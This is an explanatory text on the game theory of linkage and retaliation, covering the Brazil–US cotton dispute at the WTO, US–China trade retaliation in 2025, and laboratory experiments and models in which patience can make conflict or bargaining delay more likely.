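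The remaining explanation is that repeated games have many equilibria. When the chance of another round is 0.5, players with one partner can settle on cooperating in both games, only in the easy one, or in neither. Montez and colleagues found it puzzling that players didn't separate the games when linking went badly, since two partners can achieve with each other anything they could achieve with different people. But one player can't separate the games alone. If Y defects in the hard game and X keeps cooperating in the easy one, Y has to understand that X is offering to limit the conflict to the hard game, rather than showing that X will tolerate any defection.

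Cooperating in one game may not help players cooperate in another. Duffy and Fehr (2014) had people play a repeated stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one after the other, with anonymous partners. Players seemed to judge each game by its own payoffs, since neither success in the stag hunt nor failure in the prisoner's dilemma carried over to the other game.

Lausanne players with one partner were quicker to give up on both games than players with two, but no slower to try again. At 0.5, 77 per cent of those who had defected in both games did so again in the next round, compared with 79 per cent of those with two partners. The rules forbade players to communicate, and the average match at 0.5 lasted only four rounds. A player who wanted to keep a quarrel over the hard game from affecting the easy one could show it only by continuing to cooperate in the easy game, and the match might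 end before the partner had worked out why.

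## Brazil's cotton dispute and retaliation across sectors of trade

Unlike the players in Lausanne, governments can tell a rival in advance where they will retaliate and why. Brazil objected to American subsidies to cotton farmers. It announced that it would raise tariffs on American goods from 7 April 2010, and it began preparing to suspend American patents and copyrights as well.

Brazil and the United States compete to sell cotton to the same mills, so each sale is a rival good. Subsidies lead American farmers to grow more, which lowers the price everyone else gets. Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees trade agreements and rules on disputes about them, and both had promised to limit such subsidies. A country cooperates by keeping that promise, even if its own farmers would gain from breaking it. *'Optimal' Retaliation in the WTO* (Grossman and Sykes,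 2011) reports that American support for cotton averaged $3.55 billion a year from 2000, while the crop was worth an average of $4.26 billion.

### Seven years to get permission

Brazil complained to the WTO about American cotton subsidies in September 2002. A WTO panel ruled in its favour in 2004, and the appeal judges upheld most of the ruling in March 2005. The panel found that the United States had given subsidies that WTO rules prohibit outright, including "Step 2" payments to mills and exporters that bought American cotton, and cheap government guarantees for loans to foreign buyers of American farm products. The rules allow other subsidies unless they harm another member, but the panel found that payments to farmers that rose when cotton prices fell had done so by depressing the world price.

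The United States had until July 2005 to withdraw the prohibited subsidies, but Step 2 continued until August 2006. Brazil asked to retaliate for $350 million of Step 2 payments made after the deadline. The arbitrators refused, because WTO rules allow retaliation only while a violation continues. Grossman and Sykes note that people call this feature the "three-year free pass". Brazil did not get permission to retaliate over the remaining subsidies until November 2009.

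Such a delay weakens the threat. Suppose a country gains 1 a year from a forbidden subsidy and plans to keep it permanently, but retaliation starts only after seven years. To deter the subsidy, the retaliation has to cost the country at least 1.43 a year at a yearly discount factor of 0.95, or at least 2.09 a year at a factor of 0.9.

WTO arbitrators can't raise the penalty to make up for the delay, since they must tie it to the harm done. They estimated that the payments to farmers cost growers outside the United States about $3 billion a year. Brazil had roughly 5 per cent of the market, so they allowed it $147.3 million a year in retaliation. For the loan guarantees, they set a formula based on how much the United States used them, which came to $147.4 million for the 2006 fiscal year. The total was $294.7 million, compared with the roughly $3 billion Brazil had asked for.

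If every injured country had retaliated for its own losses, the United States would have faced close to the full $3 billion in penalties for its payments to farmers. Only Brazil tried to, so the penalty was about a twentieth of the estimated harm.

### Why tariffs would have hurt Brazil

Brazil bought $18.7 billion of American goods a year, far more than the $300 million worth it would have needed to tax, but most of these goods were machines, parts and materials for Brazilian companies. According to *Status of the WTO Brazil-U.S. Cotton Case* (Schnepf, 2014), Brazil argued that tariffs would raise its companies' costs and its consumers' prices, and so harm Brazil more than they harmed American exporters.

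Suppose an American firm sells a Brazilian factory a part for 100 and makes a profit of 10. If the next-best supplier charges 130, a tariff high enough to stop the sale costs the American firm 10 and the factory 30. If the next-best supplier charges 102 instead, the factory loses only 2.

Suspending intellectual property rights avoids this problem. If Brazil lets its own firms make a patented American medicine without paying for the patent, the American owner loses royalties and Brazilian patients pay less. Brazil would gain immediately from the punishment, though foreign companies might later become reluctant to bring new products there. The suspension would also give American drug companies and film studios a reason to lobby against cotton subsidies.

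WTO rules discourage this kind of cross-retaliation. A country must first look for a way to retaliate in the same sector, then in another sector under the same agreement. It may turn to a different agreement, such as the one on intellectual property, only if those options are not "practicable or effective" and the circumstances are serious enough. The arbitrators said Brazil could not choose patents merely because they would put more pressure on the United States. But they accepted that retaliation could be ineffective if it would hurt Brazil more than the United States.

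The arbitrators therefore let Brazil exclude machines and materials from the goods it was expected to tax, as well as some consumer goods for which the United States supplied more than 20 per cent of its imports. This left $409.7 million of goods that Brazil could tax without undue harm, Raja (2009) reported in *Brazil can retaliate to tune of $294.7 million against US, says WTO*. Brazil could retaliate in patents, copyrights or services only if its total entitlement rose above that figure, which the arbitrators would update each year. McGivern (2009) criticised the 20 per cent benchmark. Grossman and Sykes called it arbitrary and doubted that Brazil would have had trouble replacing every kind of American machine or part.

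The entitlement soon exceeded the limit, because the amount due for the loan guarantees had grown. The official figures, mostly from USTR's *Subsidies on Upland Cotton*, a case history by the Office of the US Trade Representative, are as follows:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Yearly amount for payments to farmers | 147.3 |
| Amount for loan guarantees, 2006 | 147.4 |
| Limit for retaliating in goods alone, from 2007 imports | 409.7 |
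| Total allowed for 2010 | 829.3 |
| Part that Brazil planned to take in tariffs on goods | 591 |
| Remainder, for intellectual property | 238.3 |

Schnepf gives $268.3 million as the part eligible for cross-retaliation. The two figures are compatible because Brazil could have taxed slightly more goods than it had to.

Brazil could impose $829.3 million in retaliation whether it used tariffs alone or tariffs and patents, so cross-retaliation, unlike linking airline routes, did not enlarge the punishment. Including patents made the threat less costly for Brazil to carry out and therefore easier to believe.

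### What the United States paid

The two governments reached an understanding on 1 April 2010, six days before the tariffs were due. The United States agreed to pay $12.275 million a month into a fund for Brazil's cotton industry, or $147.3 million a year, equal to the retaliation that the arbitrators had allowed over the payments to American farmers. It also agreed to raise the fees on the loan guarantees, but it continued to subsidize its own cotton growers.

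This was probably a good bargain for the United States. Brazil could restrict $829.3 million in trade and rights, but American companies would have lost less than that, because an exporter that loses a sale also saves the cost of supplying it. The payments cost less than the retaliation if companies would have lost at least 18 cents for each dollar affected. A company that loses patent royalties saves almost nothing in costs, so if Brazil had taken the full $238.3 million in royalties, that loss alone would have exceeded the yearly payment.

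Grossman and Sykes describe two views of the purpose of retaliation. One is that it should make countries obey, so a violator must lose more from retaliation than it gains from breaking the rules. The other is that it should make a violator bear the harm it causes, so that it breaks the rules only when its gain exceeds that harm. Cash suits the second purpose better than tariffs do, because a tariff destroys some of the gains from trade while a payment only transfers money. But the payment must cover everyone's losses, and the United States was paying only for Brazil's 5 per cent of them.

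The United States also found a way to reduce the retaliation it could face. In 2010 it stopped guaranteeing loans to Brazilian banks and loans for exports to Brazil, both of which counted heavily in the formula for how much Brazil could retaliate. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reported that this lowered Brazil's entitlement, although total use of the loan guarantee programme had risen since 2008. Brazilian farmers benefited because they no longer faced subsidised American competition at home, but farmers elsewhere gained nothing.

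The United States cut its payment to Brazil in September 2013 and stopped paying in October. By then it had paid nearly $496 million, assuming that the payments began in May 2010. Under USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute (WT/DS267)* (2014), the settlement that the two governments signed in October 2014, it paid a final $300 million, bringing the total to about $796 million. IATP, an institute that campaigns on farm trade, argued that $147 million of the $300 million was a year of payments the United States already owed. But according to USTR, the 2010 agreement on payments expired with the new farm law on 7 February 2014. If so, the United States had skipped about four monthly payments, or $49 million, before the agreement expired.

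Brazil gave up its right to retaliate in return for the money and stricter limits on loan guarantees. It also promised not to bring a new case before 30 September 2018 against the American cotton programmes then in force. The two governments expressly left open whether the United States had ever carried out the WTO's rulings.

### What the threat achieved

The farm law of 2014 removed cotton from the main programmes that protect American farmers against low prices and revenue, and offered growers subsidised insurance instead. The Congressional Research Service thought this change would probably not have happened without Brazil's case. Cotton growers still did fairly well, receiving $484 million to ease the transition, and more than $1 billion for other eligible crops over three years (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

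In February 2018, less than eight months before Brazil's promise was due to expire, Congress made cotton eligible again under the name "seed cotton". Monke and Stubbs (2018), in *Agriculture Funding in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018*, cite an official forecast that this would cost $3 billion over ten years, before savings elsewhere. The National Cotton Council (2025), the industry's organisation, estimates that growers received an average of $312 million a year from the restored programmes between 2018 and 2024, with yearly amounts ranging from $6 million in 2021 to $987 million in 2019.

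These payments are much smaller than the $3.55 billion a year of the early 2000s, but the two figures do not cover the same programmes. American spending on cotton had also been falling since 2006, partly because world prices were higher, so Brazil's threat to retaliate cannot explain all of the difference. By making that threat, Brazil won about $796 million for its cotton industry, tighter loan guarantees and a gap of about four years in one kind of American support, but it did not end the subsidies. Once it had sold its right to retaliate, Brazil would have had to win a new case to get another.

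### Three kinds of linkage

Diplomats use "linkage" to mean several things. One is a single bargain in which two governments exchange concessions on separate issues, as X and Y do with their two items. Folmer and von Mouche, in *Analysing the Folk Theorem for Linked Repeated Games*, give the example of the European Union and Russia, which jointly settled Russia's entry to the WTO and its participation in the Kyoto climate agreement.

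A government may also punish a breach of one agreement by withdrawing cooperation under another, as Brazil threatened to do. Perez, in *Multiple Regimes, Issue Linkage, and International Cooperation*, describes this as taking spare enforcement power from one area and using it in another. Brazil's threat then became part of a bargain of the first kind, because Brazil traded its right to retaliate for money and policy changes.

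The third kind penalises countries that refuse to join an agreement. A country that stays out of a climate agreement has broken no promise, but it still benefits when others cut their emissions. Members can press it to join by excluding it from something they can reserve for themselves, such as a free-trade area. Perez warns that using trade measures to force countries into the Kyoto agreement would probably have broken WTO rules.

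### An exchange that neither issue allows alone

Folmer and von Mouche studied when linking repeated games lets patient players reach outcomes that they could not reach by treating each game separately. One of their examples works well as a story about two countries, A and B, that share a river and a fishery. In each, a country can make a concession that costs it something and helps the other:

| | Cost to the country conceding | Gain to the other country |
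|---|---|---|
| A concedes on the river | 3 | 2 |
| B concedes on the river | 1 | 5 |
| A concedes on the fishery | 1 | 5 |
| B concedes on the fishery | 3 | 2 |

Each issue is a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries concede on the river, A gets 2 and B gets 1. If both also concede on the fishery, each gets 3 in total. But A's concession on the river is wasteful, because A loses more from it than B gains. A makes it only because B would otherwise get nothing in return for conceding on the river.

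If they handle the issues separately, A can reduce this waste by conceding on the river only half the time. B's gains then just cover its costs, and A averages 3.5. If they reverse the roles on the fishery, each country gets 3.5 in total, and no separate arrangements can give both more. If they link the issues, B always concedes on the river, A always concedes on the fishery, and neither makes its wasteful concession. Each then gets 5 − 1 = 4. Since they gain equally, even governments that worry about relative gains could accept the bargain.

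The exchange also requires less patience. A country that breaks it saves 1 and then loses 4 a round, so the patience threshold is 0.2. The threshold for mutual concessions on the river alone is 0.6, because A would save 3 by defecting and then lose only 2 a round.

Folmer and von Mouche proved that linking issues always widens the range of outcomes players can sustain when two conditions hold, as they do here. First, the issues mirror each other, so each player's position in one is the other player's position in another. Second, the outcome with the highest total payoff in a single issue leaves one player worse off than it could guarantee by itself, as B is when it concedes on the river without getting anything in return. Linking adds nothing if the issues are scaled copies of each other, or if no outcome leaves any player below the payoff it can guarantee.

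The gains and losses in the two disputes don't have to mirror each other exactly. If every figure for the fishery were half as large, B would still gain 2.5 there for a concession that loses it 1 on the river. If the figures were less than a fifth of their original size, A's concession would no longer make up for B's loss. Just and Netanyahu (2000), in *The importance of structure in linking games*, are more cautious about linking two prisoner's dilemmas. They found that when the issues are fairly symmetrical, linking mostly adds outcomes far from full cooperation, which matter mainly to parties that find full cooperation unfair.

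### When voters punish too

Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) models a government that plays one repeated game with a foreign government and another at home, for example with its own voters. If it defects in either game, cooperation can break down in both, because the voters punish it for cheating the foreign government and the foreign government punishes it for cheating the voters.

Suppose a government would gain 3 by breaking a trade agreement and then lose 2 a round, but would gain 1 by breaking a promise at home and then lose 4 a round. The minimum discount factor for keeping each commitment separately is 0.6 for the trade agreement and 0.2 for the promise. Pooling the two, as for linked airline routes, gives a threshold of 0.4. At a discount factor of 0.5, the government keeps the trade agreement only because its voters would punish a breach. Lohmann describes this as a surplus of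 credibility at one level making up for a deficit at the other.

But at a discount factor of 0.3 the link destroys cooperation at home, just as linking a hard game to an easy one can destroy cooperation in the easy one. Lohmann also gives conditions under which governments do better by keeping domestic and international issues apart. The link works only if voters are willing to withdraw their cooperation over a treaty that may hardly affect them.

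### Smaller agreements and unequal power

Linking two agreements can reduce membership of the one used as leverage. Carlo Carraro and Carmen Marchiori analysed this problem in 2003. Suppose ten countries can join a research pact and a pollution pact. The research pact is worth 2.5 to each member, however many join. Cutting pollution brings a net loss of 2 to five of the countries and 3 to the other five, and each country that cuts pollution gives every other country a benefit of b. If the pacts are separate, all ten countries join the research pact and none joins the pollution pact. If countries must join both or neither, only the five with the smaller loss join.

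The link has then produced five cuts in pollution and halved the research pact. In this example, all ten countries gain from the link if b is above 0.5 and lose if b is below 0.5. At b = 0.4, each cut would bring the other nine countries a combined 3.6, more than it costs, but all ten would be better off keeping the pacts separate.

Onder (2010), in *Structure of International Cooperation in Trade, Investment and Environment*, studied agreements under which an injured country may withdraw only concessions equivalent to those it has lost, much as in the WTO. Under this limit, linking a trade agreement to an environmental one can weaken enforcement, especially when consumers can easily substitute one traded good for another.

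Retaliation favours countries with something to withhold. By the arbitrators' calculation, a country with 1 per cent of the cotton market could have claimed only about $30 million a year for the payments to farmers. The same subsidies hurt Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, for which cotton is a main export. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), they also took their case to the WTO, but sought compensation rather than the right to retaliate. Brazil was allowed, but not required, to spend its American money on cotton projects in Africa.

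### Tariffs, magnets and chips

The United States and China retaliated against each other in 2025 without an arbitrator to set a limit. In April the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to as much as 145 per cent, and China answered with 125 per cent. China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons. A truce in May brought the tariffs down, but the United States then accused China of holding back licences and restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Both sides relented after further talks. In July the United States decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 artificial intelligence chips in China again, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of the deal over magnets.

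The same thing happened in the autumn. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China announced much broader controls on rare earths, and President Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. After he met President Xi in South Korea on 30 October, both governments suspended their new export controls, and the United States cut its tariffs by ten percentage points.

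The critics' first two objections fit these events well. A tariff dispute spread to minerals, software and chips, and made trade less reliable in rare earths, which had needed no such licences before April. The effect of power is less simple. The United States buys far more from China than China buys from it, so in a contest of tariffs alone it had more to tax. But China had leverage from its small trade in rare earths, which had few other suppliers. American manufacturers could not quickly buy them elsewhere, just as Brazilian factories could not easily replace some American parts.

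## When a longer future makes fighting pay

Reciprocity depends on both sides remaining able to retaliate, as the United States and China were after each exchange of tariffs and export controls in 2025. If one of them could have won the whole dispute with a single move, it would have had no retaliation to fear, and the more it cared about the future, the more the victory would have been worth.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, used a model of conflict over time to show that rivals can waste more on conflict when they value the future more. The waste also grows with the rivals' initial resources, how fast those resources can grow, and how effective conflict is. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a related idea in the laboratory.

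### The price of an armed peace

Suppose X and Y contest a prize worth 100 in every round, and each must spend 30 on arms each time to keep its claim to a share. If they settle, they split the prize and each gets 50 − 30 = 20. If either attacks, the fighting destroys 30 of the prize, and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 70. After paying for arms, the winner has 40 and the loser −30, an average of 5.

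Settling is better if there is only one round. But the loser of a fight can never arm again, so the winner keeps the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms. By fighting now, each party can expect an average of 50 in each later round, compared with 20 if they settle. Fighting is better if

5 + 50δ/(1 − δ) > 20/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ > 1/3.

In the two-item game, X and Y could cooperate only if δ was high enough. Here they settle only if δ is low enough.

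The two parties are equally likely to win, so neither expects to gain at the other's expense. They gain on average because fighting destroys 30 once and then saves them a combined 60 on arms in every later round. If a fight destroys D and the two sides together spend A a round on arms, the critical value of δ is D/(D + A). It rises from 1/3 to 0.6 if the fighting destroys 90 instead of 30, or if each side's arms cost only 10. Peace is therefore easier to keep when war is more destructive or arms cost less.

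The parties may also spend more on arms as the future matters more to them. McBride and Skaperdas let the parties in their model choose how much to spend. When fighting destroys half of the prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles each side's spending, because a permanent victory is worth much more.

### Split or flip

McBride and Skaperdas recruited 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, for the experiment. They played for the payoffs above, but the choices had neutral names, "split" the points or "flip" for them. Each pair chose once, at the start of a match, and that choice also determined their payoffs in any later rounds. Students knew the chance of another round and changed partners after every match.

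| Chance of another round | Average value of settling | Average value of fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students chose to fight more than twice as often when the match could continue. Peace was rarer still, because either side could start a fight alone.

The order of the three probabilities made some difference. Among students who started at 0, the share of choices to fight rose from 22 per cent to 51 per cent at 0.5 and 73 per cent at 0.75. Among those who started at 0.75, the share was 57 per cent, then 59 per cent at 0.5 and 35 per cent at 0. In both groups, the larger change was between matches that could not continue and matches that could. There was no clear overall difference between 0.5 and 0.75, which fits a theory in which people switch to fighting when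 the probability rises above 1/3.

Five students never switched to fighting, perhaps because they disliked the risk. At 0.75, the loser of a fight ended up with −30 and the winner with an average of 340, while settling brought each an average of 80 for certain. The 27 per cent who fought when there was no second round are harder to explain, since fighting lost them 15 on average. Some may have enjoyed the gamble or misunderstood it. But a student who expected the partner to fight had nothing to lose by fighting too.

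The students could not disarm, retaliate or change their minds later, so they were choosing between a steady income and a lottery. Most of them understood that the lottery's prize grew with the length of the match. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the value of a permanent victory, but McBride and Skaperdas made victory permanent in the rules, so the results do not show how often real victories are permanent.

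### A beaten party cannot punish

McBride and Skaperdas took their three probabilities from Dal Bó's experiment in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, which had the opposite result. Dal Bó's subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and defected less when another round was more likely. The two results are compatible with each other and with the folk theorem, which concerns players who face the same game in every round. In Dal Bó's experiment, a player who had just suffered a defection could defect in the next round, whereas the loser of a fight over the prize of 100 can do nothing afterward.

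Disarmament shows the effect of losing this threat most clearly. If X and Y both give up their arms and split the prize, each gets 50 a round instead of 20. If X then secretly spends 30 on arms and seizes the whole prize from an unarmed Y without destroying any of it, X gets 70 in that round.

If Y can rearm after X breaks the agreement, both return to armed peace and get 20 each per round. X gains 20 once and loses 30 in every later round, so the usual formula gives a threshold of (70 − 50)/(70 − 20) = 0.4, and patient parties can stay disarmed. If Y can never rearm, X gets 70 now and 100 in every later round. That beats 50 a round at any δ, and X's advantage grows as δ rises. At δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 500 to X and breaking it is worth 970.

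X and Y are therefore stuck with arms they would both like to give up, and the cost of these arms makes fighting worthwhile. A court that could enforce disarmament would remove both the arms and this reason to fight. McBride and Skaperdas note that people who value the future highly have more reason to build such institutions, so patience may also lead to peace.

They suggest that the same reasoning helps explain why the First World War continued after the stalemate in the trenches was clear to everyone. Each side still had some chance of dominating the other for a long time afterwards. This fits the contrast between the high commands and their battalions, since a battalion could expect retaliation the next day, but a government that won the war might never have to face the same enemy again.

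### A rival that is getting stronger

X and Y were equally strong, but a side may also fight because its rival will be stronger later. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested this reason with a model from political scientist James Fearon's work on preventive war.

In each round, A offers B a share of a prize worth 1. If B refuses, they fight, which reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner keeps the whole prize in every later round. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first round but only a 30 per cent chance in any later round.

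At δ = 0.7, B can expect about 2.13 from fighting at once. If B waits, A will need to offer only 0.24 a round to keep B from fighting. Even if A gives B the entire prize in the first round, B's total is only 1.56, so B should fight. A could promise larger shares later, but B knows A would have no reason to keep the promise once A was strong. At δ = 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.8, and B should accept any first offer of about 0.73 or more. With these numbers, no first offer can prevent a fight if δ is above 0.5.

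Tingley had 36 students play at each of these two values. After some practice, they refused 63 per cent of first offers at δ = 0.7 and 51 per cent at δ = 0.3, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap was much clearer for generous offers. Students refused 61 per cent of offers of 0.7 or more at δ = 0.7, and 35 per cent at δ = 0.3. Many of the other refusals at δ = 0.3 were probably responses to bad offers, because even with practice, students in A's position offered an average of only 0.63, less than B should accept.

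A can avoid fighting if it can pay B enough in advance. At δ = 0.7, B would need 1.57 in the first round, and A would still do better by paying that than by fighting. But the prize is worth only 1. A might borrow the difference or make it up by conceding something in another dispute, provided that the concession did not shift power again. Payment can't solve the problem between X and Y. McBride and Skaperdas show that fighting can be the better choice in their model even with no limit on what one side can pay the other, because no payment removes the cost of staying armed.

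### Holding out for better terms

A long future can also delay cooperation when nobody can win permanently. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that earlier work on reciprocity had concentrated on how governments keep agreements and neglected how they first bargain over which agreement to choose.

In his model, two governments negotiate a treaty and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under its terms. A longer future helps sustain cooperation in the second stage, as usual, but it also gives each government a reason to hold out for better terms in the first, because both will live with the treaty for longer.

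Suppose there are only two possible treaties. One gives the first government 1 a year and the second nothing, and the other does the reverse. Without a treaty, both lose 5 a year. If the governments discount the future by 10 per cent a year (a δ of about 0.9), getting the better treaty for ever is worth 10 more than getting the worse one. Holding out costs a government 5 a year compared with accepting the worse treaty. Holding out therefore breaks even if the other side gives in at a rate of 5/10, or 0.5 a year. If the rate were higher, the government would never give in first, and if it were lower, it would give in at once.

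When both hold out, each must be giving in at that rate. Together they reach agreement at a rate of one a year, so the average delay is a year, and the chance of a treaty within the first year is 63 per cent. If they discount the future by only 5 per cent, the better treaty is worth 20 more, each gives in at half the previous rate, and the average delay is two years. As the discount rate approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit.

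The governments themselves may not mind the delay much. In this example, it uses up one-eleventh of the value they place on a treaty at either discount rate, because patient governments also care less about waiting a year. People who suffer from the lack of a treaty lose more when the delay is longer. The model also has equilibria in which one government gives in immediately, so a long future makes a standoff possible but not certain.

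Fearon's main illustration is the arms race of the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to deal with each other for decades, so on the usual theory they had good reason to work out how to verify an agreement and stop, but they kept building. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought the arms race was costly but that the Soviets would have to give in first.

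Difficulty with verification is the obvious alternative explanation. The Soviets refused inspections on their territory because they expected the inspectors to spy, and serious talks on limiting missiles began only after satellites had made inspectors less necessary. Fearon accepts that this mattered but points out that Dulles supported a 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection mainly to relieve public pressure for arms control. Even after satellites eased the problem in the 1960s, the two sides argued at length over which missiles to count and how many each could have. The memo is good evidence of how Dulles reasoned but weaker evidence that a better offer would have ended the race, since some American officials seem to have preferred the race to any agreement the Soviets might have accepted.

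Trade talks fit the model better. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made their important concessions just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired in 1967. Until then, each side could hope that another would give way.

### Could they split the difference?

The governments in the example can choose only between two treaties. If they could propose anything in between and knew each other's positions, standard bargaining theory predicts that they would agree at once, however patient they were. Fearon acknowledges this but replies that a government may find it hard to make new offers, because it has to win over its own ministries and interest groups each time.

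Private information can also restore the delay. A government that can easily live without a treaty may hold out to prove it, and when waiting does it little harm, it has to wait longer to be convincing. But as the harm from delay disappears, agreement comes almost immediately in some models with private information and the wait becomes endless in others, depending on their assumptions, so the theory alone can't establish that patience causes delay.

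In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) report that, in a random sample of international agreements, those without an expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. This is what Fearon's argument predicts, although governments may tend to put expiry dates on simpler or less important agreements, which would be quick to negotiate anyway.

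Bearce and colleagues suggest that negotiators can use expiry dates to speed up talks. But an expiry date can create a known last round, from which cooperation may unravel. Governments that expect to renegotiate can avoid this unraveling, but the more certain they are that the old terms will carry over, the more reason they have to fight over those terms in the first negotiation.

### Goods that confer power and goods won for good

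Whether longer and more frequent dealings help rivals, as the usual advice assumes, depends on how winning one contest affects the next. Getting a parking space today doesn't make someone stronger tomorrow, and an airline that loses a passenger can cut its fare next week. But winning a fortress, an oilfield that pays for an army, or control of a government may decide who wins later. In a civil war, Fearon notes, a faction that gains power can eliminate its opponents with a single defection, so tit for tat may not work.

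A good that confers some power need not lead to a fight. States that worry about relative gains, for instance, could divide the benefits of an agreement so that the balance of power between them stays the same. This is harder when the good is a single hill or capital city, because any division favours whoever holds it.

For fighting to pay, the victory also has to last. In *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015) studied two groups that contest a country's land. They found that a longer future makes open conflict more likely to be the only equilibrium, even when both groups would do better by settling. But they caution that the case for fighting depends on assuming that the winner keeps the land forever without further arms. A loser who could start another war might wipe out the winner's gains.

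With a prize of 100, the critical δ rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if the winner has to keep spending 30 a round to hold down a disarmed rival. If the loser keeps arming too, each party can expect an average of 20 a round in later rounds, the same as from settling. Fighting then brings no later benefit to make up for the destruction, so the parties should settle however much they value the future.

Linkage can help if the loser keeps some power elsewhere. Suppose X and Y have disarmed and also trade with each other, which earns each of them g a round. X can still seize the prize for good, but Y can then refuse to trade. Ignoring any temptation to cheat on the trade itself, X keeps the agreement if

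g ≥ 50 + 20(1 − δ)/δ.

The trade has to be worth at least 70 a round to X at δ = 0.5, but only about 52 at δ = 0.9. A longer future helps keep the peace again, because Y can still punish X over trade, which X's victory did not settle. But the trade has to be worth more than half the prize, and Y must still be free to stop it after losing everything else.
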